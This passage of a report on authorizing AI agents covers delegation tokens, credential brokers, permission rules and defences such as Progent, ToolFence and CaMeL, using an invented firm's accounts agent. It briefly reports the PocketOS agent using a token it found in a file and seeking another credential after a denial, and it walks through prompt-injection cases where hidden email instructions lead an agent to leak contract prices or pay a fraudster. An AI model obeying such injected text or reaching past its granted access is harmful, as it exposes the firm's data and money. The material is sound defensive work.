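The main agent gives the sub-agent the identifier, both caveats and *s*₂, but keeps *s*₀ and *s*₁ to itself. The service has *k*, so it can recompute the chain and confirm that it ends in *s*₂. If the sub-agent deletes the supplier caveat, it needs *s*₁ to make the token valid again, and it can't calculate *s*₁ from *s*₂. It can add a caveat that reads "payments up to £10,000", but the £5,000 limit still applies because the service requires every caveat to hold.

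Narrowing a copy of a token restricts only the recipient, because the main agent still has the wider one. Cryptography also can't correct a mistake in the original permissions. Zhou and Zhang describe CAPMAS, a system that combines Macaroons with scopes selected by meaning. Its cryptography prevents later delegation from widening the scope, but the initial choice of scope may depend on a model.

A service needs the secret key to check an ordinary Macaroon, which is awkward when many services have to check the same token. The Cloud Security Alliance proposes that each delegation carry a signed record of who authorized whom, when and with what scope. Any service could then verify the whole chain without contacting a central registry. A service that checks offline might accept a delegation after someone has withdrawn it, which is one reason to keep such tokens short-lived.

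### One chain for the accounts agent

Suppose the accounts agent hands the search for the stationery contract to a sub-agent. The clerk can read 5,000 documents and prepare payments of up to £10,000. The agent's grant, which the firm wrote by folder because that is easier than listing files, covers 8,000 documents in the purchasing folders and payments of up to £5,000. The sub-agent's task requires only the 60 documents about this supplier and no payments.

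| Limit applied | Documents it covers | Documents still allowed | Largest payment still allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The clerk's rights | 5,000 | 5,000 | £10,000 |
| The agent's grant | 8,000 | 1,500 | £5,000 |
| The sub-agent's task | 60 | 25 | None |

The sub-agent can access only the documents that appear in all three sets. The clerk may open 1,500 of the 8,000 purchasing documents, and those 1,500 include 25 of the 60 documents about the supplier, so the sub-agent can read 25 documents. If the document service checked only the agent's grant, the clerk could use the agent to read the other 6,500 purchasing documents.

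A token listing 1,500 documents would be unwieldy and soon go out of date. It makes more sense for the token to name the clerk, the agent and the supplier, and for the document service to look up the clerk's current permissions for each file. The service can only do this if every token exchange preserves the clerk's identity.

In practice, sub-agents may use the main agent's credential. At the IETF meeting, Karthik Rampalli said that every request then appears to come from the main agent, whichever sub-agent made it. In the example, the sub-agent would gain access to 1,475 more documents and the ability to prepare payments. Rampalli proposed a record for each delegation. Other participants questioned whether this needed a new mechanism, since a credential that works only with a private key is hard to share and OAuth already has ways to discourage sharing.

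Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) point out in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* that delegation can branch and merge. If the accounts agent works for both the clerk and the finance manager on one report, combining their rights could reveal the manager's documents to the clerk. Giving the agent only the rights they share avoids this, but may leave it with too few to complete the report. The firm could instead run a separate task for each of them and let the manager decide what to pass on.

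### Keeping secrets out of the model's context

An access token in the prompt is text like any other, so an injected instruction could get the model to copy it into a message or payment reference. The token can also end up in logs. OpenAI therefore recommends keeping credentials outside the context window (the text the model can read at one time) and having a credential manager or similar service issue short-lived tokens.

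A credential broker makes authenticated requests for the agent. The model produces a tool call that specifies, for example, a supplier and an amount, and the broker checks the request before adding the secret. Zhou and Zhang describe two research designs. MiniScope passes on an agent's requests during a session without showing the agent any reusable credential. In SUDP, the user approves an operation described in a standard format, and a custodian that holds the credentials carries out only that operation.

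A broker would have made the PocketOS deletion less likely, because the coding agent found its token in an ordinary file. A broker that accepts any request from the agent wouldn't help, though, because an attacker who controls the agent can use the secret without stealing it. The broker also becomes a valuable target, because it may hold credentials for every system the agents use.

Credentials can also enter the prompt through the user. MCP has a feature called elicitation, which lets a tool's server ask the user for more information during a task. NIST warns that someone could use elicitation to request a password, although the MCP specification tells developers not to use it for sensitive information.

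### An hour or five minutes?

Most tokens are bearer tokens, which work for anyone who has them. A shorter lifetime gives a thief less time to use a stolen token, but how much this reduces the harm depends on how fast the thief can act.

Suppose someone steals a token that gives access to the agent's 1,500 permitted documents, and the document service allows 20 reads a minute. The thief can read 1,200 documents if the token has an hour left, and 100 if it has five minutes. A token stolen at a random moment has half its lifetime left on average, so the thief can read an average of 600 documents with an hour-long token and 50 with a five-minute one. If the thief finds the token in a log ten minutes after it was issued, the hour-long token still works for 50 minutes, but the five-minute token has expired.

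The shorter lifetime may make no difference for payments, because a script can send four payments of £5,000 in a few seconds and reach the daily limit of £20,000. The payment limit and the restriction on payees do more to reduce that loss.

Shorter lifetimes also mean more renewals. Over an eight-hour day, the harness would need 96 five-minute tokens for each service instead of eight hour-long ones, and an outage at the authorization server would stop the agent sooner. Whatever the harness uses to get new tokens also needs protection, because a thief who takes over the machine can keep renewing them until someone notices. The problem is greater for agents that work overnight, because the clerk isn't there to sign in again. At the IETF meeting, Paul Carlton proposed a way to let programs keep working for an absent user without the usual long-lived refresh token, but participants questioned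 whether it belonged in that working group.

Firms can also make stolen tokens harder to use with Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession (DPoP). The harness holds a private key and uses it to sign a proof for each request, so a token copied from a log is useless without the key. NIST recommends such methods for both people and software. In September, NIST (2026) published its final guidelines on protecting tokens. *NIST and CISA finalize token security guidance for federal cloud systems* (Jadhav, 2026) reports that they cover issuing, verifying and revoking tokens.

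### Where the standards stand

In their February 2026 paper, Booth and colleagues proposed a project at NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE). They asked, among other things, whether an agent's identity should be fixed or change with each task, and how to establish least privilege when nobody can fully predict what the agent will need to do. Besides OAuth, SPIFFE and MCP, they were considering SCIM, a standard for creating and removing accounts across systems, and NGAC, a standard for attribute-based access control. They intended the project to produce a practical guide based on an example that NIST would build in its laboratories from commercial products.

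The proposal covers agents inside organisations and leaves outside agents from untrusted sources for later. It also excludes retrieval-augmented generation, so the project probably won't solve document permissions in a firm's search index.

NIST received more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the listing for a conference talk scheduled for 10 November. The listing describes the project as a planned demonstration. The project's web page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, links to a summary of the comments and invites further feedback on a rolling basis. The practice guide does not yet exist, but NIST has begun a series of blog posts, the second of which, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), appeared in late October.

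The main proposal at the IETF is *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization*, by Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues (2026), whose employers include Amazon's cloud business, OpenAI and Okta. It explains how to apply OAuth and the IETF's work on workload identity to agents, without defining new protocols. The workload identity group, WIMSE, has since adopted the proposal, and a working group draft replaced the original in September 2026. Adoption means that the group has agreed to work on the proposal. The text can still change a great deal before it becomes a published IETF document, if it ever does.

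*Workload Authorization Grant* (Carleton, 2026), a draft by an Anthropic employee, covers platforms that run many agents for each customer. Each agent gets an identifier that the platform never reuses. To get an access token, the agent presents a grant signed by the platform. A service that trusts the platform's signing key for that customer doesn't need to register every agent separately.

### Are the existing standards enough?

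NIST argues that established identity standards are the right foundation, though they will need to evolve. In its August post, it attributes many current problems to old mistakes such as shared passwords, permanent keys and overly broad permissions. Kasselman and colleagues take a similar view. Yaroslav Rosomakho presented their draft in July, describing agents as workloads that interact with users, models and tools. He said the aim was to find and fill gaps in existing standards.

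Some people at the meeting objected to the word "workload". One said the draft conflated definitions. Another doubted that every agent qualifies as one, citing software that has only a client name and a secret. Aegis Labs (2026) went further in its response to NIST, arguing that agents are a third class of actor, distinct from people and service accounts, and need their own authorization model. The Cloud Security Alliance also warns against forcing agents into an identity model designed for a different kind of software.

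Readers raised two other objections in comments on NIST's August post. One wrote that permissions control what an agent can reach but not what it does with that access. This is true, but a new kind of credential would have the same limitation, and the remedy is to check individual actions. A commenter from Hushmesh, a company working on an alternative, argued that anyone who accepts an agent's identity must also trust the organisation behind it, including its operators and key management. These dependencies accumulate when agents from several organisations work together. This second objection is stronger, and the NIST project has postponed the part of the problem where it matters most.

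Existing standards can already support the chain from the clerk to the sub-agent for the accounts agent, which works inside one firm. The firm's own software may be the bigger obstacle. The OpenID Foundation (2026), which maintains OpenID Connect, told NIST that agents and their users expect detailed access control from infrastructure that is "still maturing in its use and deployment". If the firm's payment system accepts only a permanent API key, the system can't identify which clerk or agent made a request. The firm would have to put a broker in front of the payment system to hold the key, check the task token and record the names of both the clerk and the agent.

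## Writing permission rules and checking each action

A broker that holds the payment system's key needs rules for deciding which requests to pass on. Agent frameworks often leave the firm to write these rules. An audit in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) found that common frameworks control which tools an agent has but do not, by default, check whether each call is authorized. Unless the firm adds that check, an accounts agent with a payment tool can pay anyone.

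### Where a rule can apply

A firm can limit which tools it offers the model, when a call may run, what arguments the call may use, what data comes back and what access a sub-agent receives.

| What the rule limits | Example for the accounts agent | What the agent could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Tools on offer | Mailbox search, document search and payments, but no tool for editing supplier records | Use those three tools in any way |
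| Timing of a call | No payment until the agent has found the matching order | Then pay any amount to any account |
| Arguments | At most £5,000, to the bank account on the supplier's record | Make a payment within the limits that nobody wanted |
| Data returned | At most ten passages per search | Search many times |
| Sub-agent's access | One supplier's documents and no payment tool | Disclose those documents |

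The simplest way to limit an agent is to remove a tool, but the accounts agent can't do its job without the payment tool. Most of its protection therefore has to come from rules about the arguments it can pass to its tools.

Some products already support such rules. OpenAI's security overview for workspace agents, which companies can set up in ChatGPT, describes limits at two levels. Administrators choose which apps and actions are available and can restrict the parameters that an action accepts across the workspace. The person building an agent can add constraints for that agent. Actions that change data need human approval by default.

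*Authority Is Not a String* (2026) describes CapScope, a harness for coding agents. CapScope limits the authority of the whole task before the agent reads any project files or tool output, so an instruction hidden in a file comes too late to raise that limit. When the agent creates a sub-agent, it must state the subtask and the access it is requesting, and the sub-agent's authority must stay within the task's limit.

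### A rule for the payment tool

The invented firm could write its payment rule like this:

```
when the accounts agent calls prepare_payment(order_id, account, amount):

    order    = the open order with this order_id, from the purchasing system
    supplier = the supplier on that order, from the supplier records

    DENY   if there is no such order
    DENY   if account differs from the supplier's account on file
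    DENY   if amount is below £0.01 or above £5,000
    DENY   if today's total plus amount is above £20,000
    ASK    if amount is more than the order has left to pay
    ALLOW  otherwise

when the agent calls a tool that has no rule:  DENY
```

Suppose the agent has already prepared £6,000 of payments today. It then calls the tool to pay £840 for order 1187 to the stationery supplier's account on file. The order has £840 left to pay, so the rule allows the call and the day's total rises to £6,840.

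If a fraudulent email says the supplier has changed banks, the agent might make the same call with a new account number. However convincing the email was, the rule denies the call because the number doesn't match the supplier's record.

The agent then tries to pay £1,290 for order 1203. The order was for £1,200, but the supplier added a delivery charge. The account passes the check and the payment is within both limits, but the amount is £90 more than the order, so the harness sends the request to the finance manager for approval.

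The model writes all three arguments, so an injected instruction can influence them. The rule compares them with records that the agent can't change. It also excludes a free-text payment reference, which could reveal a colleague's salary to someone outside the firm. The payment system can use the order number as the reference instead.

The order check would also stop the accounts agent from renewing a software subscription on its own initiative, because nobody would have placed an order. A rule that checked only the payee and amount could allow the renewal. If someone had left an old order for the subscription open, however, the payment would go through, because the rule's only evidence of a payment's purpose is a record that a person created.

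### Progent: rules that a model drafts

A firm can write one payment rule by hand, but an agent that handles many kinds of request may need different rules for each. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to draft the rules and ordinary code to enforce them.

Each Progent rule names a tool, allows or forbids its use, and sets conditions on its arguments. The code checks the forbidding rules before the allowing ones and blocks any call that matches neither. It then returns the reason to the agent, so the agent can try another way of doing the task.

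The model drafts the initial policy from the user's request and the list of tools, before it has seen any outside text. It can propose changes as the agent gathers information. In one example, a user asks an agent to carry out a to-do list in an email. The initial policy allows only a search for that email. One task on the list is to send a summary of recent emails over Slack, a workplace messaging service, so the model proposes adding three tools. After the agent looks up the user's Slack name, the model proposes allowing messages only to that name.

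Progent applies a change automatically if it only narrows the policy. If Calls(*P*) is the set of tool calls that policy *P* allows, a new policy *P*′ is a narrowing when:

Calls(*P*′) ⊆ Calls(*P*)

An SMT solver, which determines whether logical conditions can all be true together, tests this by looking for a call that *P*′ allows and *P* does not. Changing "up to £5,000 to any supplier" to "up to £840 to the stationery supplier" allows no such call. Adding a new bank account allows one, so that change needs approval. Instructions injected through an email might cause the model to propose the new account, but they can't make the solver classify the change as a narrowing.

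Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, a benchmark of banking, messaging, travel and office tasks in which attackers plant instructions in tool results. Progent cut the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0%, and agents completed about as many tasks as before. On ASB, another benchmark, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%.

In these runs, every proposed expansion was approved automatically to simulate a careless user. The results are therefore good evidence for the drafted rules but don't show how much the approval step adds. In a separate AgentDojo test, a person reviewed the initial policy and every expansion, and no attacks succeeded. Only 6% of updates were expansions, so the reviewer would have had few to consider.

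*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) objects that malicious tool results could lead Progent's updates to relax its limits. The solver prevents this only if the approver rejects bad expansions. Progent also can't stop an attack that stays within the task's permissions. For example, Shi and colleagues describe an attacker tricking an agent into favouring one product among several valid choices. They excluded two attacks of this kind from their AgentDojo tests.

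### ToolFence: where each argument came from

An attacker can change the recipient of a transfer without changing the tool or the amount. *ToolFence* (Li, Cao and Xiao, 2026) calls this within-tool hijacking. Its system checks the source of each sensitive argument as well as its value.

Before the agent starts, a separate model converts the user's request into a set of permissions. This model receives only the request and trusted tool definitions. Each permission specifies one tool, how many times the agent may use it, and where each sensitive argument must come from. The source can be the user's request or a specific field in a specific tool's output. If the clerk asks the agent to pay the stationery invoice, the permission could allow one payment and require the account number to come from the supplier-record lookup.

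Ordinary code then checks every call against these permissions. It also tracks the stage of the task, so it can reject a call made before the agent has found the order and allow the same call afterward. An account number from an email counts as data and can't create a permission. If the agent needs a permission that isn't in the initial set, another isolated model reviews the request and may grant it.

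When Li and colleagues removed the source check from ToolFence, the attack success rate on ASB rose from 5.1% to 24.0%, with Llama 3.3 70B as the agent. ToolFence did worst on AgentLAB, a benchmark of attacks spread across several records that the agent reads during a long task. With Qwen3-max, it reduced the attack success rate from 76.3% to 29.4%, which is still far too high for an agent that can move money unsupervised. Li and colleagues explain that a malicious step can look like a necessary part of the work, and the reviewing model may then grant more access than it should.

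ToolFence also failed when the user's own request contained the attacker's account number, described as belonging to a new landlord. Similarly, if a clerk copied a fraudster's bank details into a request, ToolFence would accept them as the user's choice, but the firm's payment rule would reject them because they don't match the supplier record.

### AC4A: permissions on resources

A rule about one tool doesn't cover other routes to the same data. If an agent can open a contract through document search, a file tool or a web browser, the firm has to restrict all three. *AC4A* (Sharma and Grossman, 2026) attaches permissions to the resource instead of to each tool.

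In AC4A, an application arranges its resources in a tree, such as a calendar divided into years, months and days. A permission combines part of the tree with an action, for example reading June 2026. The application's developer writes a function that converts each call into the permissions it needs. AC4A subtracts the permissions the user has granted from those the call needs, and allows the call only if none remain. An agent with permission only to read June could not read July or add an event on 29 June. For agents that use a browser, AC4A applies the same permissions by covering parts of the page.

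Sharma and Grossman demonstrated this on the history of a tic-tac-toe game and on a flight booking that involved a calendar, a travel site and a payment wallet. The system blocked the calls it was supposed to block, but Sharma and Grossman did not measure attack success, task success or cost.

AC4A would suit the firm's documents better than its payments. It can't directly express a condition such as "less than $200", so a developer would have to define a checkout under $200 as a separate resource. Permissions also last until someone removes them. An agent with permission to change one event on a date could later use that permission to delete another event on the same date.

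### PRISM and MiniScope: choosing the smallest set

Logs show which tools an agent used, but not whether it needed them. Luo, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*, test this by removing tools in a sandbox and running the task again. They define a tool's necessity as a difference between two probabilities, with the other available tools held the same:

necessity = Pr(success with the tool) − Pr(success without it)

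In one example, an assistant with 47 tools looks for a failed software release in the logs and files a bug report. It used a terminal command in 31% of runs, so past use would suggest keeping the terminal. Removing it made no measurable difference, because the agent could read copies of the logs with a file tool. Success fell from 93% to 5% without the file tool.

Trying every combination of tools would take too long, so PRISM trains a model on 512 sandbox runs per benchmark to predict the results of the others. PRISM then groups similar tasks into roles and assigns a role from the task description before the session starts. If two roles seem plausible, the agent gets only the tools they share, and the user has to approve any others. This happened in 6.8% of sessions.

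The average number of tools per role fell from 45.7 to 9.9. Luo and colleagues also report that the "blast radius", which they use to mean the share of high-risk tools an attacker can reach from one compromised tool, fell from 100% to 15.9%. This measure is narrower than the harm the firm estimated for its accounts agent, because one payment tool can be enough to empty an account. PRISM would keep that tool, since the task fails without it, and would not restrict whom it can pay.

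MiniScope, which also keeps reusable credentials away from the agent, chooses among OAuth scopes. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) explains that MiniScope works out which scopes contain others and uses an integer program to find the combination of whole scopes with the lowest total weight. The MiniScope paper does not discuss whether there is only one best answer. Suppose the accounts agent could confirm an order by reading either the purchasing folder or the supplier mailbox. Neither scope contains the other, so the "least" privilege depends on the weight someone has assigned to each.

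### Fixed rules or a model's judgement?

| System | What the researchers tested | Attack success | Task success without attacks | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progent | AgentDojo, with GPT-4o | 39.9% before, 1.0% after | About the same | No time or token figures |
| ToolFence | AgentDojo, with Qwen3-max | 21.2% before, 0% after | 66.3% before, 64.3% after | 1.63 times the running time, on 200 cases |
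| PRISM | 325 tasks from three benchmarks, and 486 AgentDojo attacks | 58.2% before, 6.1% after | 79.4% before, 78.2% after | 12.9 minutes of preparation, with 32 sandboxes in parallel |
| AC4A | Two case studies | Not measured | Not measured | Not measured |

The table can't be used to rank the systems, because the tests used different models and attacks. PRISM also counts an attack as successful if the agent carries out any high-risk action. Luo and colleagues did run Progent against the same 486 AgentDojo attacks, of which 20.5% succeeded, but they wrote its policy templates themselves, so the result is weak evidence about rules drafted by a model.

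Those templates show a drawback of rules written by people. Task success was 76.3%, about three points lower than with full access, and Luo and colleagues attribute the loss to tasks the templates didn't cover. People can still write very effective rules when they know which tools to trust. In the Progent study, for example, manual rules reduced attack success on ASB to zero.

Another option is to have a model judge every call. Li and colleagues compared this with ToolFence on ASB, using Llama 3.3 70B. The judge stopped almost as many attacks as ToolFence, but the agent took twice as long. Without a defence, attacks succeeded 45.4% of the time, and the agent completed 40.1% of its tasks while under attack. With the judge, attacks succeeded 7.0% of the time, and the agent completed 42.0% of its tasks but took 3.6 times as long as without a defence. With ToolFence, attacks succeeded 5.1% of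 the time, and the agent completed 44.3% of its tasks in 1.8 times as long.

The stronger argument against relying on a judge is that an attacker can keep trying. Christodorescu and colleagues point out that if a monitor correctly denies access 99% of the time, attackers can search for the 1% of cases it misses. A line of code that compares an amount with £5,000 gives the same result however the attacker words the email. But a fixed check will also reliably enforce a bad rule, and a model that drafts rules or grants extra permissions can still make mistakes.

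For the accounts agent, people should write the payment rule, because the task is repetitive and an error is expensive. A model could draft narrower rules for document searches, where requests vary more. Progent allows this combination, because a firm can set general rules that the drafted ones can't override. A judge could help with questions that are hard to express in code, such as whether a payment looks unusual for this supplier. The judge should be able to stop a call that the rules allow, but not permit one that they deny.

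### Choosing a plan that fits the grant

All these systems can give an agent more access than the task needs if the agent has chosen an intrusive plan. Zhou and Zhang's November 2026 survey compares two ways to prepare a report. The first processes approved records locally, and the second retrieves a larger dataset and sends it to an outside analysis service. The second plan may need all of its permissions, even though the first would produce an equally good report.

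They therefore propose that the agent look for a plan whose required permissions lie within the task grant, the authority the user has already delegated:

find a plan *π* in Π such that Needs(*π*) ⊆ *G*

Here Π is the set of plans that do the job well enough, Needs(*π*) is the set of permissions that plan *π* requires, and *G* is the set of granted permissions. To check the stationery invoice, the accounts agent could read the purchase order, which the clerk may open, or request access to a board paper that lists approved suppliers. Only the plan that uses the purchase order fits the grant. If no plan fits, the agent can ask for a specific extension, offer a more limited result or ask the user to clarify the task.

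MiniScope minimises the permissions for a plan the agent has already proposed, so it may miss a different plan that is less intrusive. Plans can also be hard to compare. If one reads sensitive files inside the firm and another sends less sensitive files outside it, the firm has to decide which it prefers.

### When "send this summary to Alice" becomes "may send mail"

A good plan and a correct policy are not enough if the software enforces something broader. Zhou and Zhang's other condition is that everything the implementation allows must also be allowed by the approved policy:

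*α*(*E*(*M*(*P*))) ⊆ ⟦*P*⟧

*P* is the approved policy, and *M*(*P*) is the set of credentials and checks that implement it. *E* gives all the effects that those controls allow, and *α* translates these effects into the policy's terms. ⟦*P*⟧ is the set of effects that the policy permits.

Suppose a user approves the request "send this summary to Alice". The policy records the action, the content and the recipient, so ⟦*P*⟧ contains one effect: sending this summary to Alice. The system then issues a token that carries only the permission "may send mail". The mail service checks that the token is genuine and has not expired, so it will accept a message that sends the summary to Bob or a salary review to Alice. Both effects are outside ⟦*P*⟧, so the condition fails even though every component did its checks correctly.

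The mail service can't recover the missing limits from the token. The firm has to make the service check the recipient and content, or have a broker enforce those limits before the request reaches the service. If the firm uses a broker, it must be the agent's only route to the mail service, because an agent that could contact the service directly would still have the broad permission. The firm can test this by sending forbidden requests straight to the service. Proving that the condition holds is harder, because it requires policies in a language that software can analyse, a complete description of what each tool can do, and no unchecked routes.

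The condition works in only one direction. An implementation that blocks all mail satisfies it, but the user can't send the summary.

### Two sub-agents and one daily limit

A limit can also fail when several agents share it. Suppose the accounts agent divides a busy day's invoices between two sub-agents and gives each a copy of its £20,000 daily limit. Both obey their limits, but together they can spend £40,000 that day. Over the five working days between the finance manager's reviews, the possible loss doubles from £100,000 to £200,000.

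The firm could instead give each sub-agent a limit of £10,000. That keeps the total at £20,000, but it blocks legitimate work if one sub-agent receives £14,000 of invoices and the other £3,000. A shared £20,000 limit would be better, as long as the system checks and updates the running total in a single step.

Suppose today's total is £18,000 and two sub-agents each want to make a payment of £1,500. If both read the total before either updates it, each calculates £19,500 and goes ahead, and the real total reaches £21,000. Zhou and Zhang recommend checking the remaining amount and reserving part of it in one indivisible step. The first request then reserves £1,500 and raises the total to £19,500. The second would raise it to £21,000, so the rule denies it. ToolFence reserves permitted uses in this way before it runs a call.

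A reservation has to stay in place if the payment system stops responding, because the payment may have gone through. Giving each payment an identifier lets the payment system recognise a repeat. This works for conventional software, which normally retries the same request. But an agent may change its plan after a timeout and replace one payment of £1,500 with two of £750, which would have new identifiers. The payment rule can catch this if it counts reserved amounts when it calculates how much is still owed on an order.

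Surapani and colleagues reviewed 89 sources on authorization for agents and found that the two main unresolved gaps were enforcement while the agent is running and limits on combined actions. A daily payment total is one of the easier limits to set, because the firm can add up the payments. A total for disclosure is harder to set, since ten harmless passages may reveal something confidential when read together. The firm therefore also has to limit where data can go after the agent has read it.

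### False denials and outdated rules

Rules that deny legitimate work can also stop an agent from completing its tasks. When Li and colleagues removed ToolFence's ability to grant missing permissions, task success under attack fell from 44.3% to 35.8%, lower than with no defence, while attack success barely changed. In a separate test, ToolFence accepted all 227 legitimate requests, but a version that checked only the tool's name did too, so the test probably contained few difficult cases.

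The invented firm can measure false denials before it enforces its payment rule. Suppose it tests the rule on last month's 300 legitimate payments and finds that the rule would have denied nine, or 3%. Six went to suppliers that really had changed banks, and three were for orders that someone had closed too early. The firm should keep the account check and have someone confirm the suppliers' new bank details by phone and update their records. For closed orders, it could change the rule from DENY to ASK.

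The message an agent receives after a denial can also affect what it does next. The PocketOS agent looked for another credential when its own didn't work, and an agent that learns only that a call failed may do something similar. The payment rule's denial message could instruct the accounts agent to stop work on that invoice and report the problem to the clerk.

Rules can also become wrong when a tool changes. Suppose the payment tool adds an optional currency field. The rule still checks that the number is no more than 5,000, but 5,000 Kuwaiti dinars are worth more than twice as much as £5,000. ToolFence's check would catch this, because a permission has to cover every argument in the call, including new ones. A tool can also change while its name and arguments stay the same. Zhou and Zhang give the example of a tool that starts forwarding data to an outside service.

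Sharma and Grossman consider maintaining these descriptions AC4A's biggest practical limitation. If a calendar's permission function lists only January for a call that actually reads until mid-February, AC4A enforces the wrong limit. Rules for web pages break even more easily. AC4A leaves visible any page element that has no matching rule, so a redesign could expose information that AC4A used to hide.

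The firm can reduce this risk by recording the version of each tool that its rules were written for and blocking new versions until someone has reviewed them. The review should test the three payment calls from earlier and a call with an unexpected argument, and check where the tool sends data. Calls that the rule should deny are especially important to test, because employees will usually report a rule that blocks their work but may not notice one that has stopped blocking anything.

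## Keeping untrusted text from directing an agent

The payment rule works because the firm can check each payment against its records. It has no record of which facts belong in an email to a supplier, so rules that check individual calls protect money much better than they protect information.

### How a hidden instruction uses permitted tools

Suppose the invented firm gives the accounts agent a fourth tool, for replying to suppliers who ask when they will be paid. A dishonest supplier emails this question and adds instructions, hidden from human readers, for the agent to find a rival's contract and quote its prices in the reply.

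The clerk asks the agent to answer the morning's queries. The agent reads the email, and the model wrongly treats the hidden request as part of the job. The agent searches for the contract, which is one of the 5,000 documents the clerk may open. It then writes a reply that includes the prices, and the mail tool sends it to the supplier.

This is the confused deputy problem again, and every permission check passed. Surapani and colleagues describe it as untrusted content borrowing the user's authority. An ordinary access check traces the delegation from the clerk to the agent, but not how the supplier's email led to the search and the reply.

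The theft was possible because the agent had access to private data, read untrusted content and had a channel to the outside. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI security, named this combination the "lethal trifecta" in 2025. If the agent could not read supplier email, the attacker could not reach it this way. If it could not search documents, the attacker would have little to steal, and without the reply tool it would need another way to send the prices out. Channels to the outside can be easy to overlook. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) notes that even a public web search can have effects that outsiders observe, such as a change in a website's visitor statistics.

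The trifecta describes data theft. An attacker who injects instructions to make a payment needs only untrusted content and a tool that moves money, so removing the agent's access to private documents would not prevent the payment.

### How often do attacks succeed?

Researchers often measure these attacks with AgentDojo, the benchmark that Shi and colleagues used to test Progent. The version that Costa and colleagues used has 97 user tasks and 36 attacker goals across four settings. In each attack test, AgentDojo checks separately whether the agent completed the user's task and whether it achieved the attacker's goal.

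In January 2025, NIST's AI Safety Institute used AgentDojo to show how much test results depend on the attacker's effort. Against an agent running Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time, while the strongest new attack, which the testers had developed against that model, succeeded 81% of the time. Making 25 attempts at each attack raised the average success rate from 57% to 80%.

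Newer models resist injected instructions far better than older ones in some settings. VentureBeat reported results from the February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, the developer's report on the model's tests. In a restricted coding environment, none of 200 attempts succeeded, even without additional safeguards. When the model operated a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. The chance of at least one success within 200 attempts was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

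OpenAI tests its models with GPT-Red, a model it trained to find successful prompt injections. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that in August 2026 about 0.05% of direct attacks, in which the user tries to override higher-priority instructions, succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol. Indirect attacks, which arrive in emails, files or tool results, succeeded 3.77% of the time. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published in September, reports that the success rate of indirect attacks fell from 3.77% to 0.21% per query. OpenAI also uses its GPT-Red approach to train the models, so an attacker with different methods might do better. Also in September, Anthropic described Claude Mythos 5.1 as its most robust model to date on an external benchmark of indirect injection.

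A rate of 0.21% per attempt can still be too high for a mailbox that accepts email from anyone. If attempts were independent, the chance that at least one of 200 emails would succeed is:

1 − (1 − 0.0021)²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.34, or 34%

The formula is only a rough guide. It predicts almost certain success within 200 attempts against Claude Opus 4.6 on the graphical interface, but the measured figure was 78.6%, so some situations evidently resist repeated attacks. An attacker who learns from each failure could also do better than the formula predicts.

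### Training and filters

OpenAI's improvement came from adversarial training, in which a model is trained to resist attacks while still completing legitimate tasks. Other developers use filters, such as a classifier that checks text for malicious instructions before the agent reads it. AgentDojo includes a different kind of filter, in which the model starts by discarding any tools it won't need. In tests by Costa and colleagues, this reduced successful attacks from 152 to 20.

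Both methods are worth using, but like a model that judges each call, they can be beaten by an attacker who keeps trying. Christodorescu and colleagues reviewed 11 attacks on real agents, including Microsoft Copilot and Claude Code, and found that most of them involved a failure to control where information could flow.

### Labelling data

Information-flow control labels data by where it came from and who may see it. Ordinary software checks these labels before a tool runs and bases its decision on them, so it doesn't have to recognise an attack.

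Fides, a system that Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, uses two kinds of label. An integrity label marks data as trusted or untrusted. A confidentiality label lists who may read it. When the agent combines two pieces of data, the result is untrusted if either piece was, and only people who may read both can read the result:

readers(*x* and *y*) = readers(*x*) ∩ readers(*y*)

For example, if finance and purchasing may read a contract, and finance and the directors may read a board paper, only finance may read a summary of the two. The summary has this label even if it quotes neither document, whereas a filter that searches for copied text could miss such a summary.

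Costa and colleagues give two basic policies for tool calls. One allows a consequential action, such as a payment, only if the call and all its arguments come from trusted data. The other lets the agent send data only if every recipient may read it. In the theft example, the supplier isn't among the contract's permitted readers, so the second policy blocks the reply even if the model follows the hidden instruction.

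Nobody can reliably tell which parts of a prompt influenced a model's output, so the software has to label the output as untrusted if anything in the prompt was untrusted. Once the accounts agent has read one supplier email, the first policy would block every payment it tried to make for the rest of the task.

### CaMeL: planning before reading

CaMeL, which researchers at Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, avoids this by separating the model that plans from the model that reads untrusted text. It builds on a design that Willison proposed in 2023. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes how CaMeL works. A privileged model receives the user's request and writes a plan in a restricted form of Python. A quarantined model reads the untrusted text and extracts values from it, but has no tools. An interpreter runs the plan and makes the tool calls.

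For the stationery invoice, the privileged model might write this plan:

```
email   = read_mail(sender="stationery supplier", date=today)
invoice = extract(email, fields=[order_id, account, amount])
prepare_payment(invoice.order_id, invoice.account, invoice.amount)
```

The privileged model writes the plan before the quarantined model reads the email, and never sees the email. An instruction in the email to search for salary records therefore cannot add a document search to the plan. The quarantined model might follow the instruction, but it can only return an order number, an account number and an amount.

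An attacker can still choose those values. If a fraudulent email contains a new account number, the agent will send the planned payment to the wrong account. CaMeL therefore records the sources and permitted readers of every value, and the interpreter checks them before each tool call.

### One account number, from email to blocked payment

Suppose the fraudulent email asks the invented firm to pay £840 for order 1187 to the new account.

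1. The mail tool returns the email. The interpreter labels it untrusted, because anyone can write to the mailbox, and readable by the finance team.
2. The quarantined model extracts the account number. The number gets the same labels as the email, even if it looks valid and the email names the right supplier.
3. The plan calls the payment tool with order 1187, the new account number and £840.
4. The payment tool's policy requires a trusted account number. The interpreter finds the untrusted label and denies the call, so no money leaves the account.

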